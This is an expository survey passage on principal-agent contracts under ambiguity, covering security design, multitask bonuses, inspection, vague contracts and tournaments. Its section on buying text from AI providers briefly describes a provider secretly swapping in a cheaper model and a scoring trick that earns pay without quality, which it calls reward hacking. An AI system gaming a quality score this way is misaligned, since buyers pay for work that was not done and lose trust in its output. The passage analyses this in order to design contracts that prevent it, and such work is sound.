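Debt and equity both appear in *Robust Security Design* (Lee and Rajan, 2018). An entrepreneur, the agent, raises money from investors and then chooses his effort. Both sides are risk-neutral and have multiplier preferences around the same best guess of the cash-flow distribution. θ_E is the entrepreneur's trust in that guess, and θ_I is the investors'.

Suppose first that the contract can specify effort. A party with multiplier preferences acts as if outcomes that are bad for it were more likely than the best guess implies. The weight on each outcome changes in proportion to e^(−payoff/θ). If the investors worried more about low cash flows than the entrepreneur did, both sides could gain by giving the investors more in those cases and less in others. No such gains remain when the two sides distort the probabilities in the same way. If the investors receive r(x) out of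 a cash flow x, this requires

r(x)/θ_I − (x − r(x))/θ_E = constant.

The investors therefore receive a fraction θ_I/(θ_I + θ_E) of each additional unit. The rule applies only where both sides receive something, because neither can receive less than zero. Lee and Rajan work through a case with cash flows between 0 and 1, an investment of 0.3 and θ_E = 1.

| θ_I | Investors' fraction of each additional unit | Best security if the contract specifies effort | Effort | Effort if it is hidden |
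|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | Convertible debt | 0.176 | 0.096 |
| 1.422 | 0.59 | Equity | 0.168 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 0.91 | Levered equity | 0.165 | 0.052 |

With convertible debt, the investors take all the cash up to some level and a fraction of anything above it. With levered equity, the entrepreneur takes all the cash up to some level and shares the rest with the investors.

When effort is hidden, the contract must also reward the entrepreneur for high cash flows, because they are evidence of effort. He therefore receives more of the cash when cash flows are high, and the investors are compensated when they are low. The size of this adjustment depends on the likelihood ratio, which makes the contract nonlinear even where both sides share the cash. In the middle row, something close to convertible debt replaces plain equity.

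If neither side were averse to ambiguity, the model would reduce to Robert Innes's 1990 model, in which debt is the best contract provided that neither side's payment is allowed to fall as cash flow rises. Under the same condition, Lee and Rajan find that debt remains best only if the entrepreneur is not very averse to ambiguity and the investors are considerably more averse, for example with θ_E = 20 and θ_I = 4. Otherwise, the investors also share in high cash flows.

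The parties can do better if they renegotiate after the investors have observed the entrepreneur's effort and learned more about the project. They start with risky debt, which gives the entrepreneur strong incentives. Once he has chosen his effort, incentives no longer matter, so the parties can exchange the debt for a security that shares the remaining ambiguity efficiently. In an example with two possible cash flows, the entrepreneur's effort is 0.43 without renegotiation and 0.60 with it, compared with 0.68 if the contract could specify effort.

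Venture capital contracts fit this pattern better than they fit plain debt. Lee and Rajan cite Kaplan and Strömberg, who studied 213 deals and found that investors kept substantial rights to high cash flows in all of them, most often through convertible preferred stock. But other models, such as those in which investors must also make an effort that nobody can verify, predict convertible securities too. Risk aversion would also be hard to rule out, because it can look just like multiplier preferences. To tell the two apart, Lee and Rajan suggest that θ should rise as the parties learn about the firm, while a person's risk aversion should stay the same.

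## What changes when only part of the agent's behaviour is measured?

If the principal can measure only some of what the agent does, paying him more for that part can leave her worse off, because he may shift effort away from the tasks she doesn't measure. Ambiguity adds to the problem because the agent might have an action she doesn't know about that produces only what she measures, so a cautious principal can't count on getting anything else. She can respond by basing pay on additional signals or by paying for inspections.

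### Which signals should affect pay?

Holmstrom's result that an extra signal is valuable exactly when it carries news about the action is known as the informativeness principle. Let x be output, y the extra signal and f(x, y; a) their joint probability under action a. The signal is worthless if, for every action,

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a).

A signal y adds no information about the agent's action if, once the principal knows x, the chance of each y is the same whatever the agent did. Otherwise, some contract that uses both x and y makes both parties better off than one that uses x alone. Holmstrom gives the example of a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs, though the machine may fail because of a part he does not maintain. If the principal can tell which part failed, she should pay him more for the same running time when the fault was not his.

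Suppose that in the running example shirking yields 200 one time in twenty, so the principal must pay 31.25 on average to get the agent to work. Suppose also that a supervisor reports "good" 80 per cent of the time if the agent works and 40 per cent if he shirks, whatever the output. A "good" report and an output of 200 are then ten times as likely to occur together if the agent works as if he shirks. If the principal pays only when both occur, her average payment falls to 25/0.9, or about 27.8.

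Holmstrom's proof of the informativeness principle relies on the slope condition that Mirrlees showed can fail. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* finds that when this condition fails, the principle can fail too. It also finds that signals it calls "globally informative" still have value except in knife-edge cases.

In *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design*, Zhang and Fang (2026) consider a principal who sees a project's state halfway through. Paying for a good interim state helps her only if that state reveals what the agent did earlier. If it only predicts the result, such payments add nothing, though she may gain by stopping projects that are going badly. In one of their examples, a teacher gains 5 if a student's program works. The best contract that pays only according to whether the program works leaves her 2.53. If she instead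 pays 2 for passing a midterm presentation, which only early effort makes possible, she keeps 2.75.

### How a bonus drains effort from other tasks

Holmström and Milgrom published the standard model of several tasks in 1991. The agent chooses an effort eᵢ for each task i, at a total cost C(e). The principal sees signals xᵢ = eᵢ + noise and pays a salary plus βᵢ for each unit of xᵢ. The agent raises each effort until its marginal cost equals its rate of pay. He also dislikes risk, to a degree r, so noisy pay is costly to him. If a unit of effort on task i is worth bᵢ to the principal, the rates that maximise the parties' joint surplus are

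β = (I + r H Σ)⁻¹ b,

where I is the identity matrix, Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise and H is the matrix of second derivatives of C. With one task, a benefit of 1 and a cost of ½ce², this becomes 1/(1 + rcσ²), the form given in *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization* (2025).

The entry H₁₂ records how far effort on one task makes the other more costly. If the principal has no measure of the second task, she must set β₂ to zero, and the best rate on the first becomes

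β₁ = (b₁ − b₂H₁₂/H₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(H₁₁ − H₁₂²/H₂₂)).

Suppose a teacher divides effort between preparing pupils for a test, e₁, and encouraging their curiosity, e₂. The school measures only e₁. The teacher's cost is ½e₁² + ½e₂² + ½e₁e₂ − 6(e₁ + e₂), where the last term represents the satisfaction of teaching. Each one-unit increase in β₁ raises e₁ by 4/3 and lowers e₂ by 2/3. The table omits noise and is based on a value of 3 for each unit of test preparation.

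| Rate on the test | Test effort | Curiosity effort | Surplus if curiosity is worth 3 | Surplus if curiosity is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 48 | 60 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 49.5 | 58.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 48 | 54 |

If curiosity is worth 3, the best rate is 1.5, half the value of the effort it rewards. If curiosity is worth 6, the school should pay no bonus at all, because the loss of curiosity would exactly offset the gain in test results and the bonus would only make the teacher's work more burdensome. A noiseless measure of curiosity would let the school pay the full value of both efforts, raising the surplus to 54 in the first case and 78 in the second.

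The school can use these formulas only if it knows how the two efforts compete, and a principal who fears unknown actions does not know this. Suppose that in the original running example she can measure only 81 of the 100 units that work yields on average. An unknown action might produce only measured output, so she must ignore the other 19 units when she calculates her guarantee. The best share of measured output is then √(25/81) = 5/9, which guarantees her 16 instead of 25. If she could measure only 64 units, the best share would guarantee 9, so she would do better to pay nothing and accept the 10 that shirking produces. If unknown actions could also damage what she does not measure, the guarantee from a share would fall by the largest possible damage.

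### Paying for signals that are costly to produce

Carroll has a second theorem, which covers several observables. The principal sees a list z = (z₁, …, z_k), where z₁ is output. She knows that any action with average observables E[z] costs the agent at least b(E[z]), where b is a convex function. The agent may have any actions consistent with this bound, in addition to the known ones. Some contract of the form

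w(z) = α₁z₁ + … + α_k z_k + β

then gives her the best guarantee.

The proof extends the picture with the supporting line. Take any contract that guarantees the principal G and under which the agent can secure S from the known actions. A new action tempts him if its average payment exceeds b(E[z]) + S, and it leaves her with less than G if the payment exceeds E[z₁] − G. No action can do both, since G is her guarantee. The contract's average payments therefore never rise above the larger of these two amounts, which is a convex function of E[z]. A flat surface fits between the two, and that surface is the improved contract. (Carroll treats separately the case in which no new action could tempt the agent.)

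Suppose the principal can verify the agent's hours and knows that each hour costs him at least 1. Working takes 20 hours and costs him 25 in total, so she cannot verify the remaining 5. If she pays only a share of output, her guarantee is still 25, because the worst action takes no hours. Suppose she instead pays him 1 per hour and a share of the output that remains after that payment. Work yields 80 net of the hourly pay, so the best share is √(5/80) = 1/4, and her guarantee rises to (√80 − √5)² = 45. This contract is equivalent to paying the agent 0.25 per unit of output and 0.75 per hour.

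The hours are useful because the agent cannot produce them with little effort. By contrast, if the agent may have a way to get a "good" report from the supervisor with no effort, he could collect any bonus for it without doing anything useful, so the best rate on the report is zero. A signal can therefore be informative about the known actions and still deserve no weight in the contract.

The informativeness principle gives no reason to link the pay of agents who work independently, but robust contracts generally do. In *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (2024), the agents share the same unknown actions, so one agent's result still provides information about what those actions are.

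### When the signal itself is ambiguous

A principal may know that a signal is informative without knowing how accurate it is. In the supervisor example where shirking sometimes yields 200, suppose that only the agent knows how lenient the supervisor is. If the agent works, the chance of a "good" report may be anything from 0.7 to 0.9. To motivate him when the supervisor is strict, the bonus for an output of 200 with a "good" report must be about 161. When the supervisor is lenient, the principal pays that bonus more often, and her average cost is 36.3, compared with 31.25 if she ignored the report.

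Giving the report a smaller weight does not help here, because the principal should ignore it unless the chance of a "good" report when the agent works is within about 0.044 of 0.8.

Ambiguity might explain why some contracts omit seemingly relevant facts. *Ambiguity aversion and the absence of wage indexation* (Tallon and Mukerji, 2004) shows that ambiguity-averse parties leave inflation out of wage contracts unless they perceive enough uncertainty about it. This holds even if indexing wages has no administrative cost.

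If the principal and agent view ambiguity differently, even a signal unrelated to the agent's action can have value. Suppose an optimistic agent thinks the chance of drawing red from Ellsberg's unknown urn is 0.6, while the principal thinks it is 0.5. By paying the bonus only if the draw is red, the principal can lower the average amount she expects to pay from 31.25 to about 26.

If the principal instead knows how each signal behaves on average but not how the signals vary together, she should pay a separate rate for each signal, as with the commission in Zuo's model.

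Reports from colleagues are also hard to use because their accuracy depends on whether the colleagues work. In *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026) study a team in which each agent who works learns the answer to his own task, and answers to related tasks tend to agree. An agent who shirks may report anything. The principal wants a contract under which working is the only reasonable choice, whatever each agent expects of the others.

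Suppose effort costs an engineer 10 and there are two possible answers. If both engineers work, the first one's answer agrees with the principal's own knowledge 75 per cent of the time and with the second engineer's answer 90 per cent of the time. A guess agrees with either half the time. To make the first engineer work, the principal must pay him a bonus of 40 for agreeing with her, which costs her 30 on average, or 25 for agreeing with the second engineer, which costs her 22.5. But if the second engineer's pay also depends on the first one's report, each has reason to work only if the other does, and both may shirk. The principal should therefore use her own knowledge to pay the first engineer, and his report to pay the second. Ichihashi and colleagues find that the cheapest contract that prevents such shirking is always a chain of this kind. It is more expensive than it would be if the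 principal could use all the informative reports, because the chain leaves some of them out.

### Buying observation through inspection

The principal can also pay to see more. Holmstrom pointed out that she need not do so every time, and can instead investigate after poor results or at random. Suppose a check costs 20 and shows for certain whether the agent worked. In the original running example, checking every time and paying 25 for work leaves her 55. Checking one time in ten, as described earlier, leaves her 73. Checking one time in a thousand, and paying 25,000 if the check shows work, leaves her almost 75.

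*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a problem has no best contract, because the principal can always gain by checking less often and promising higher pay. The promised payments soon become absurdly large, and even a slightly risk-averse agent would refuse them. A best contract exists again if the principal cannot commit to how often she will check, so that she checks only when it is worth her while. Requiring that a check never raise the agent's pay also ensures that a best contract exists.

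Under the second restriction, the principal could promise a bonus of 100 at output 200, check every time that output occurs, and withhold the bonus if the agent did not work. The checks cost her 5 on average, so she keeps 70. Unknown actions do not reduce this amount, because they never earn the bonus. Without checks, no single contract guarantees her more than 25. Holmstrom has the principal investigate bad results, but under limited liability she does better to check good ones, because after a bad result she has no payment to withhold. All this requires a reliable check. If the agent could imitate work well enough to pass, the principal would again be paying for an ambiguous signal.

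Saig and colleagues contrast two kinds of inspection. In the models of Fallah and Jordan (2024) and of Ezra, Leonardi and Russo (2026), the principal pays to learn the agent's action. In Saig and colleagues' model, she pays for a better measure of the outcome. Either kind can cost as much as it brings in. If a task is worth 2 to the principal, costs the agent 1 and needs a check costing 1, the principal gains nothing, although the work creates a surplus of 1 before the cost of the check.

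### Inspecting claims instead of actions

Inspection can also test what the agent says. Bayrak and Bichler (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Auction Design with Deferred Inspection*, study a seller whose buyer alone knows what the item is worth to him. One of their examples is a franchise. The buyer's value v lies between 0 and 1, and he hands over his bid as a deposit. He receives the item with probability x, which depends on his bid. The seller later sees his true value at no cost, and returns part of the deposit if the bid was truthful. His net payment is then p(v). To bid honestly, he must prefer this to forfeiting any lower bid u:

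v x(v) − p(v) ≥ v x(u) − u.

He must also be willing to take part, which requires v x(v) ≥ p(v).

The seller is ambiguous about how values are distributed, and the paper considers two uncertainty sets. The smaller one contains the distributions on this range whose mean lies within known limits. If the lower limit μ is at least 0.315, the best guarantee is μ/(2 − μ), and a payment that is linear in v achieves it. With μ = 1/2 the guarantee is 1/3, and the optimal rule is:

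| Buyer's value v | Chance of receiving the item | Net payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 16v/9 | (8v − 1)/9 |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | (8 − 1/v)/9 | (8v − 1)/9 |
| 1/3 to 7/9 | v + 2/9 | (8v − 1)/9 |
| 7/9 to 1 | 1 | (8v − 1)/9 |

If all values are in fact equally likely, this rule earns 0.33 on average, compared with 0.25 for the best fixed price and 0.38 for the best rule designed for that distribution.

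The larger set contains every distribution on the range, so in the worst case the buyer has the lowest possible value, and inspection does not improve the guarantee. The paper therefore minimises regret, which here is the gap between the buyer's value and his payment. The best payment is about v − 0.17, which limits the regret to 0.17.

The model includes hidden information but no hidden action, because the buyer's value is fixed before he bids and he can't change it later. If a franchisee's profit also depended on his effort, the rule in the table could discourage that effort, because at high values he would keep only a ninth of any extra profit.

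### Buying text on the strength of a score

Companies that buy text from an AI provider usually pay by the token, a unit of text roughly the size of a short word. The provider can then save money by secretly using a cheaper model. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) proposes paying according to an automatic quality score instead. The buyer knows how often each model gets each score, but not what the models cost to run.

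Suppose she wants the large model, and knows only that it costs at most 6 cents more per text than any other.

| Score | Large model | Medium model | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| High | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

She can treat the score as a statistical test of whether the large model wrote the text, and pay a fixed sum when the text passes. Let TP be the chance that the large model's text passes, and FP the highest chance for any cheaper model. The provider uses the large model if the payment times (TP − FP) is at least 6. The payment must therefore be 6/(TP − FP), which averages

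6 / (1 − FP/TP).

She pays the least on average if she uses the test with the smallest ratio FP/TP, which passes only texts with high scores. She then pays 30 cents for each text that passes, or 12 cents on average. The largest single payment is lowest under the test with the smallest sum of errors, FP + (1 − TP), which also passes texts with middle scores. That payment is 20 cents, but the average rises to 18 cents. Saig and colleagues prove that no contract that works for every cost difference up to the bound can have a lower average payment than the first or a lower maximum payment than the second.

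The buyer could pay less if she knew the costs. If the medium model saved the provider only 2 cents and the small model 6, she could pay 20 cents for a high score, or 8 on average instead of 12. The extra payment is smaller in the paper's benchmark calculations, which use three sizes of Llama 2, an open model family, and scores from 1 to 10 awarded by GPT-4. When the buyer does not know the costs, the lowest average payment that secures the largest model rises by 15 per cent, from $4.19 to $4.82 per million tokens. The smallest maximum payment rises from $6.16 to $6.63. The paper reports this as 1.7 per cent, but its figures imply nearly 8.

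The premium is also about 15 per cent for two sets of programming problems, where each program either passes or fails. Payments must be higher for the easier set because the models' pass rates are closer together, so a pass is weaker evidence of which model wrote the program.

These contracts protect the buyer against unknown costs, but not against unknown actions. If a free trick earned a high score more than one time in five, a provider whose large model costs 6 cents would prefer the trick under the 30-cent contract. The buyer would then be paying for whatever scores well, a form of what AI researchers call reward hacking.

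The 2026 paper on adaptive contracts adds a second, costly evaluation. One of its tests uses three OpenAI models' answers to 805 prompts. Length is the free first signal, and a human comparison with a reference answer is the costly second one. Under the best contract, the buyer inspects short answers and pays $0.47 for each one the evaluator prefers to the reference. She pays $0.03 for each long answer without inspecting it. If a preferred answer is worth $2 to her, she gains $1.00 per answer, 14 per cent more than under the best contract without this flexibility.

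Another analysis uses SWE-Bench, a collection of real software bugs. The buyer first runs two tests and can then pay for eight more. If the extra tests are cheap, she should run them when the first two both succeed. If they are more expensive, she should run them only when the first two both fail, and she should not run them at all above a certain cost. This paper and its predecessor both calculate contracts from benchmark data, so neither shows how a provider would respond to such a contract.

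*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) adds another hidden choice for the provider, how many tokens the model may use on a task, and derives the best linear contract. It leaves open the question of tasks with no objectively correct answer, for which the provider would have to guess what each buyer values.

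## What if the agent is the one who dislikes ambiguity?

An agent who dislikes ambiguity is harder to motivate if the results of working are unclear, but may be easier to motivate if the results of shirking are unclear. In most of the models so far, only the principal was cautious. The agent's caution affects his incentive and participation constraints. It can raise or lower the principal's profit, and it can make the best contract pay less for better results. The principal can also exploit it by being deliberately vague about what she will pay.

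### How caution can raise or lower profit

In Kellner's model, the principal is neutral towards both risk and ambiguity. The agent is averse to both and applies the smooth criterion with φ(x) = −exp(−x/θ), so a lower θ means more caution. Suppose a task either succeeds or fails. Let u be the agent's utility from his pay after a failure, and Δ the extra utility he gets from his pay after a success. He works only if

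u + p_W Δ − c_W − F_W ≥ U (participation)

(p_W − p_S) Δ ≥ c_W − c_S + F_W − F_S (incentives).

Here p_W and p_S are the average probabilities of success from working and shirking, c_W and c_S are the costs, and U is what he gets by refusing. F_W and F_S are ambiguity premiums, the amounts by which ambiguity lowers the value of each action to him. If the true probability p has weight μ(p) and average p̄, the premium is

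F = θ ln Σ μ(p) exp(−(p − p̄)Δ/θ).

The premium is zero if the agent knows the probability or if his pay is flat. Ambiguity about work makes both constraints harder to satisfy, but ambiguity about shirking makes the incentive constraint easier to satisfy.

In one of Kellner's examples, the principal gains from this. With the numbers scaled up, the agent's utility is the square root of his pay, working lowers it by 6, shirking lowers it by 5, and refusing the contract gives him a utility of 0. Working succeeds with a known probability of 0.8. Shirking either always succeeds or never does, and the agent gives these possibilities weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the principal could observe effort, she would pay 36 for work.

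| Agent's attitude to ambiguity | Pay after failure | Pay after success | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 | 49 | 40 |
| Averse, θ = 20 | 6.1 | 47.4 | 39.1 |
| Averse, θ = 5 | 10.3 | 44.9 | 38.0 |

A more cautious agent finds shirking less attractive, so a smaller bonus is enough to deter it. His pay then varies less, and because he also dislikes risk, the principal can pay him less on average.

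Suppose instead that shirking succeeds with a known probability of 0.6, while working either always succeeds or never does, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A neutral agent still costs 40 on average. An agent with θ = 20 costs 42.8, and one with θ = 5 will not work under any contract, because a larger bonus also raises his ambiguity premium.

Kellner proves that with two actions, the agent's ambiguity aversion may raise the principal's profit if the action she wants is the less ambiguous one, but never if it is the more ambiguous one. The same holds for profit in a 1994 model by Paolo Ghirardato, in which the agent has Choquet expected utility. In the standard theory, by contrast, greater risk aversion usually lowers profit.

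More ambiguity and more aversion to ambiguity have different effects. Suppose both actions become more ambiguous by the same amount. Kellner finds that this never helps the principal if work was the less ambiguous action, because work loses some of its relative advantage, but it may help her if work was the more ambiguous one.

The agent's caution can also leave the participation constraint slack, so that he earns more than he needs to accept the job. This cannot happen with the exponential φ above or in Ghirardato's model, but it can if the agent minds ambiguity less when he is better off. Suppose that he is risk-neutral and φ is the logarithm. Working costs him 1, and he puts weight 0.7 on it always succeeding and 0.3 on it never succeeding. Shirking costs him nothing and succeeds half the time. Any contract that gets him to work must then be worth at least 12.7 to him. If he could earn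 only 10 elsewhere, the principal would have to overpay him to make him tolerate the ambiguity of working.

### Why better results may earn less

In another of Kellner's examples, a firm hires a marketing agent to sell to two customers. If the agent makes no effort, each customer buys with probability 0.3. If the agent makes an effort, the first customer buys with probability 0.5, but nobody knows how the second will respond. Suppose the second customer's probability could be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

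| Units sold | Probability without effort | Probability with effort | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 4.75 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 17.25 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 4.75 |

Two sales are the best evidence of effort, but their probability is ambiguous. The probability of exactly one sale is always 0.5 when the agent makes an effort. The payments in the table are for a risk-neutral agent who judges by the worst case, bears a cost of 1 for effort and could earn 10 elsewhere. They cost the firm 11 on average, the same as if it could observe effort. With a salary of 7 and a commission of 5 per sale, the firm would get the same effort but pay 12 on average, because the agent would fear low sales.

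Kellner proves that pay also falls at the highest outcome for an agent with smooth ambiguity aversion, if his risk aversion is small enough. But such an agent would want to hide his second sale. If he could, the firm might have to pay the same for one sale as for two.

Ghirardato found that the best contract may reward failure, even when success and failure are the only possible outcomes. If shirking has an ambiguous chance of success, an agent who earns a bonus for failing worries that shirking will succeed too often. Kellner showed that the best contract never rewards failure if work is at least as ambiguous as shirking, or if shirking's chance of success is certain to be lower than work's average chance.

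Large firms may face a similar problem. Dicks and Fulghieri (2024), in *Uncertainty, Contracting, and Beliefs in Organizations*, study a headquarters that hires division managers. Uncertainty leads the two sides to disagree about the odds, which worsens moral hazard. Contracts that hedge the uncertainty reduce the disagreement and make it cheaper to induce effort. Dicks and Fulghieri suggest this helps explain why managers' incentive pay so often includes equity.

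### Incentives that must hold under every belief

Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2011), in *Knightian uncertainty and moral hazard*, consider an agent with Bewley's preferences, who prefers one option to another only if it is better under all his beliefs. They give conditions under which the only optimal contract is a flat wage plus one bonus. Rigotti's earlier *Imprecise Beliefs in a Principal Agent Model* (2001) sets out the argument for a newly hired worker who knows less about the production process than the owner. Both parties are risk-neutral.

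Suppose work costs the agent 10, shirking costs nothing and he could earn 20 elsewhere. He believes the probability of a good result is between 0.5 and 0.7 if he works, and between 0.1 and 0.3 if he shirks. The principal puts these probabilities at 0.6 and 0.2.

If the agent must prefer work to shirking under every combination of beliefs, the bonus b must satisfy 0.5b − 10 ≥ 0.3b, which means b is at least 50. A flat wage of 5 then makes the job just acceptable, and the principal pays 35 on average. But if the agent's beliefs about work and shirking had even one distribution in common, no contract could meet this requirement, because if that distribution applied to both actions, they would bring the same average pay and work would take more effort.

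The principal's task is easier if the agent also shows Bewley's inertia and treats refusing the job as his status quo. The contract then only has to make work clearly better than refusing, and leave at least one belief under which shirking is no better than refusing. A bonus of 25 and a flat wage of 17.5 do this, at an average cost of 32.5. A maxmin agent would need the same bonus, because he would compare the lowest probabilities, 0.5 and 0.1.

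To see why there is only one bonus, suppose the good result comes in two varieties. The agent believes that if he works, each has a probability of at least 0.2 and the two together have a probability of at least 0.5. The principal thinks each has a probability of 0.3. Under the stricter rule, she pays a bonus of 50 for either variety, which is worth at least 25 to him. If she paid 40 for one variety and 60 for the other, her average cost would be the same. But in his worst case the better-paid variety would be the rarer one, and the bonuses would be worth only 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 24. Every unnecessary difference in pay gives him more to worry about, so she keeps only the one difference she needs to separate work from shirking.

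Rigotti's proof requires the agent's set of beliefs for each action to contain every distribution that gives each event at least some minimum weight, where these weights form a convex capacity. The principal's belief must also lie strictly inside this set, so that for any result the agent can imagine a lower probability than the principal does. If there are more than two actions, the contract needs at most as many different payments as there are actions. It again needs only two if costlier actions shift the probabilities towards higher output in a sufficiently regular way. However, the bonus does not necessarily go to the highest outputs.

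Selling the project to the agent no longer solves the problem, even if he has enough money. If the good result is worth 200 and the bad one nothing, the principal keeps 87.5 on average under the contract with inertia. But the agent would pay at most 0.5 × 200 − 10 − 20 = 70 for the project, because he judges it by his most pessimistic belief. Rigotti suggests this may help explain who owns firms, with the people who face the least uncertainty becoming owners and the others working for them.

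In *Moral Hazard with Non-Additive Uncertainty*, Dumav and Khan (2018) ask which actions a flat wage plus a bonus can induce, whatever the principal believes. They assume no inertia. An agent with Bewley's preferences can be induced to take an action only if its set of distributions does not overlap with that of any action that takes less effort. For a maxmin agent, the requirement is weaker: no action that takes less effort can have a set that lies within the set of the action the principal wants. For example, if work succeeds with a probability between 0.1 and 0.7 and shirking with one between 0.2 and 0.3, the maxmin agent always shirks, because shirking takes less effort and has the better worst case.

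Dumav and Khan also give sufficient conditions, which are similar for maxmin agents, for those who weigh the worst case against the best, and for those with Bewley's preferences. Costlier actions must make high output more likely, and each further increase in that likelihood must cost the agent more than the last. The bonus must then be large enough to deter shirking but small enough not to induce a costlier action than the principal wants. In the example above, a maxmin agent needs a bonus of at least 25. If he could also raise the lowest probability of a good result to 0.7 at a total cost of 30, the bonus could be at most 100. These results show that a bonus can induce the action, but not that it is the cheapest way to do so.

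### Deliberately vague contracts

In the models so far, the contract itself is clear and only its consequences are ambiguous. Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Contracts*, let the principal offer several payment rules without saying which one she will apply. The agent judges each action by whichever payment rule makes that action least rewarding. Real contracts often contain terms such as "superior materials" or "due diligence" that leave the criteria for payment open.

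In one of their examples, again scaled up, the agent can produce result A, result B or nothing, and either result is worth 200 to the principal. If he specialises in A or in B, he succeeds half the time. If he does the whole job, he always produces one of the two, with equal probability.

| Action | Chance of A | Chance of B | Cost | Agent's net payoff: 100 for A or B | Agent's net payoff: 150 for A only | Agent's net payoff: 150 for B only |
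|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialise in A | 1/2 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 | −25 |
| Specialise in B | 0 | 1/2 | 25 | 25 | −25 | 50 |
| Whole job | 1/2 | 1/2 | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The best clear contract pays 100 for either result and leaves the principal 100 on average. If she says she will pay 150 for only one of the results, without saying which, an agent who specialises fears that he has chosen the wrong one. He therefore does the whole job, and she keeps 125 on average. Her average payment is then 75 under either rule, so it is credible that she might apply either. Dütting and colleagues show that requiring the average payments to be equal never reduces her profit.

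The best vague contract consists of simple rules, each of which pays for only one outcome. Each rule only has to deter one alternative action, and the cheapest way to do this is to pay at the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio, as in the textbook model with two actions. With n actions, the principal therefore needs at most n − 1 rules. If the agent can only work or shirk, she needs just one, so she gains nothing from vagueness. If costlier actions always make higher outcomes relatively more likely, two rules are enough: one pays only for the highest outcome, to deter cheaper actions, and the other pays only for the lowest, to deter costlier ones. If pay is not allowed to fall as output rises, each rule becomes a bonus for reaching some threshold.

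Vagueness can also induce actions that no clear contract can. A clear contract cannot induce an action if some mixture of other actions produces the same distribution of outcomes at a lower cost, whereas a vague contract can, unless a single other action does so. In one example, this raises the principal's average profit from 1 to 10. The agent can gain too, if vagueness makes it worthwhile for the principal to induce a different action. If no outcome has a negative value, a vague contract can earn the principal up to n − 1 times as much as the best clear one, but this ratio has no limit if outcomes can have negative values.

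Dütting, Feldman and Rashti (2025), in *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts*, limit a contract to k possible pay schemes, since one with many may be impractical. In an example with four actions, the principal earns 1 with an unambiguous contract, 1.11 with two schemes and 1.33 with three. To find the best k schemes for inducing a given action, she divides the other actions into k groups and finds the cheapest scheme that deters the agent from each group. She then adds fixed sums so that all the schemes cost her the same.

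With k rules, she always gets at least 1/(n − k) of the profit she would make with an unlimited number. Leaving out even one necessary rule can cost her half her profit. Finding the best division of the alternatives is easy if k is 1 or close to n, but otherwise it is in general computationally hard (NP-hard), because the number of possible divisions grows quickly.

Limiting which contracts the principal may use can protect the agent. *Ambiguous Contracts* proves that the principal gains nothing from ambiguity within a class of contracts exactly when the class is ordered, meaning that of any two contracts in it, one pays at least as much as the other at every outcome. The least generous contract is then the worst for every action, so the agent behaves as if it were the only one on offer. Linear contracts are ordered, since a higher share always pays at least as much, but affine contracts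 are not, because one may have a higher fixed sum and another a higher share. A further reason to use linear contracts, then, is that they prevent the principal from exploiting the agent's aversion to ambiguity.

The agent can also protect himself by tossing a coin to decide, in the example, whether to specialise in A or in B. Under either rule, he would then earn 150 a quarter of the time at a cost of 25, for an average net gain of 12.5, compared with 0 from the whole job. To stop him, the principal would have to raise the payment to 200. She would then pay an average of 100 for the whole job, the same as under the clear contract. Dütting and colleagues use the minimax theorem to prove that if the agent can randomise in this way, a clear contract always does as well as a vague one.

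This is Raiffa's argument about Ellsberg's urn again, and it works only if the agent believes a coin toss protects him. The experimental evidence is mixed. Dominiak and Schnedler found that people who were averse to uncertainty were not more inclined to randomise, and that an appreciable number of them seemed to dislike it. In *Randomize at your own Risk*, only one randomly selected decision counted. About half of the ambiguity-averse participants treated all their choices as a single problem, so that the random selection could work as a hedge, while the other half considered each choice in isolation. A vague contract might therefore still work on many people who could in principle defeat it by randomising.

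### Tournaments

If several agents face the same ambiguity, the principal can remove it from their pay by paying them based on their relative performance. Kellner (2015), in *Tournaments as a Response to Ambiguity Aversion in Incentive Contracts*, studies two identical agents whose chances of success are ambiguous but equal whenever they choose the same action. This could happen if one manager evaluates both and neither agent knows how strict the manager is.

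Suppose two risk-neutral agents each judge a contract by its worst case. Each could earn 20 elsewhere, and effort costs him 10. He succeeds with a probability of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 if he works, and 0.3 if he shirks. An individual contract must pay a wage of 10 plus a bonus of 33.3 for success. This costs the principal an average of 33.3 per agent if the three probabilities are equally likely.

The principal could instead pay 50 to the agent who succeeds and 10 to the one who fails, or 30 to each if they tie. When both work, each is as likely to win as to lose whatever the true probability, so his expected pay is 30. An agent who shirks while the other works expects only 20 in his worst case, no more than the 30 − 10 = 20 he gets from working. The tournament costs 30 per agent, the same as if she could observe effort.

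Kellner proves that when agents are risk-neutral but averse to ambiguity, a tournament always achieves this. With two outcomes and at least three possible distributions over them when an agent works, every optimal contract is a tournament. If risk-neutral agents were not averse to ambiguity, many other contracts would do as well as a tournament. If the agents are also risk-averse, a tournament may not be optimal because it exposes them to risk, but under strong ambiguity aversion the best contract still pays an agent less when the other does well. In Kambhampati's model of independent agents, where the principal is the cautious party, the best contract pays an agent more when the other does well.

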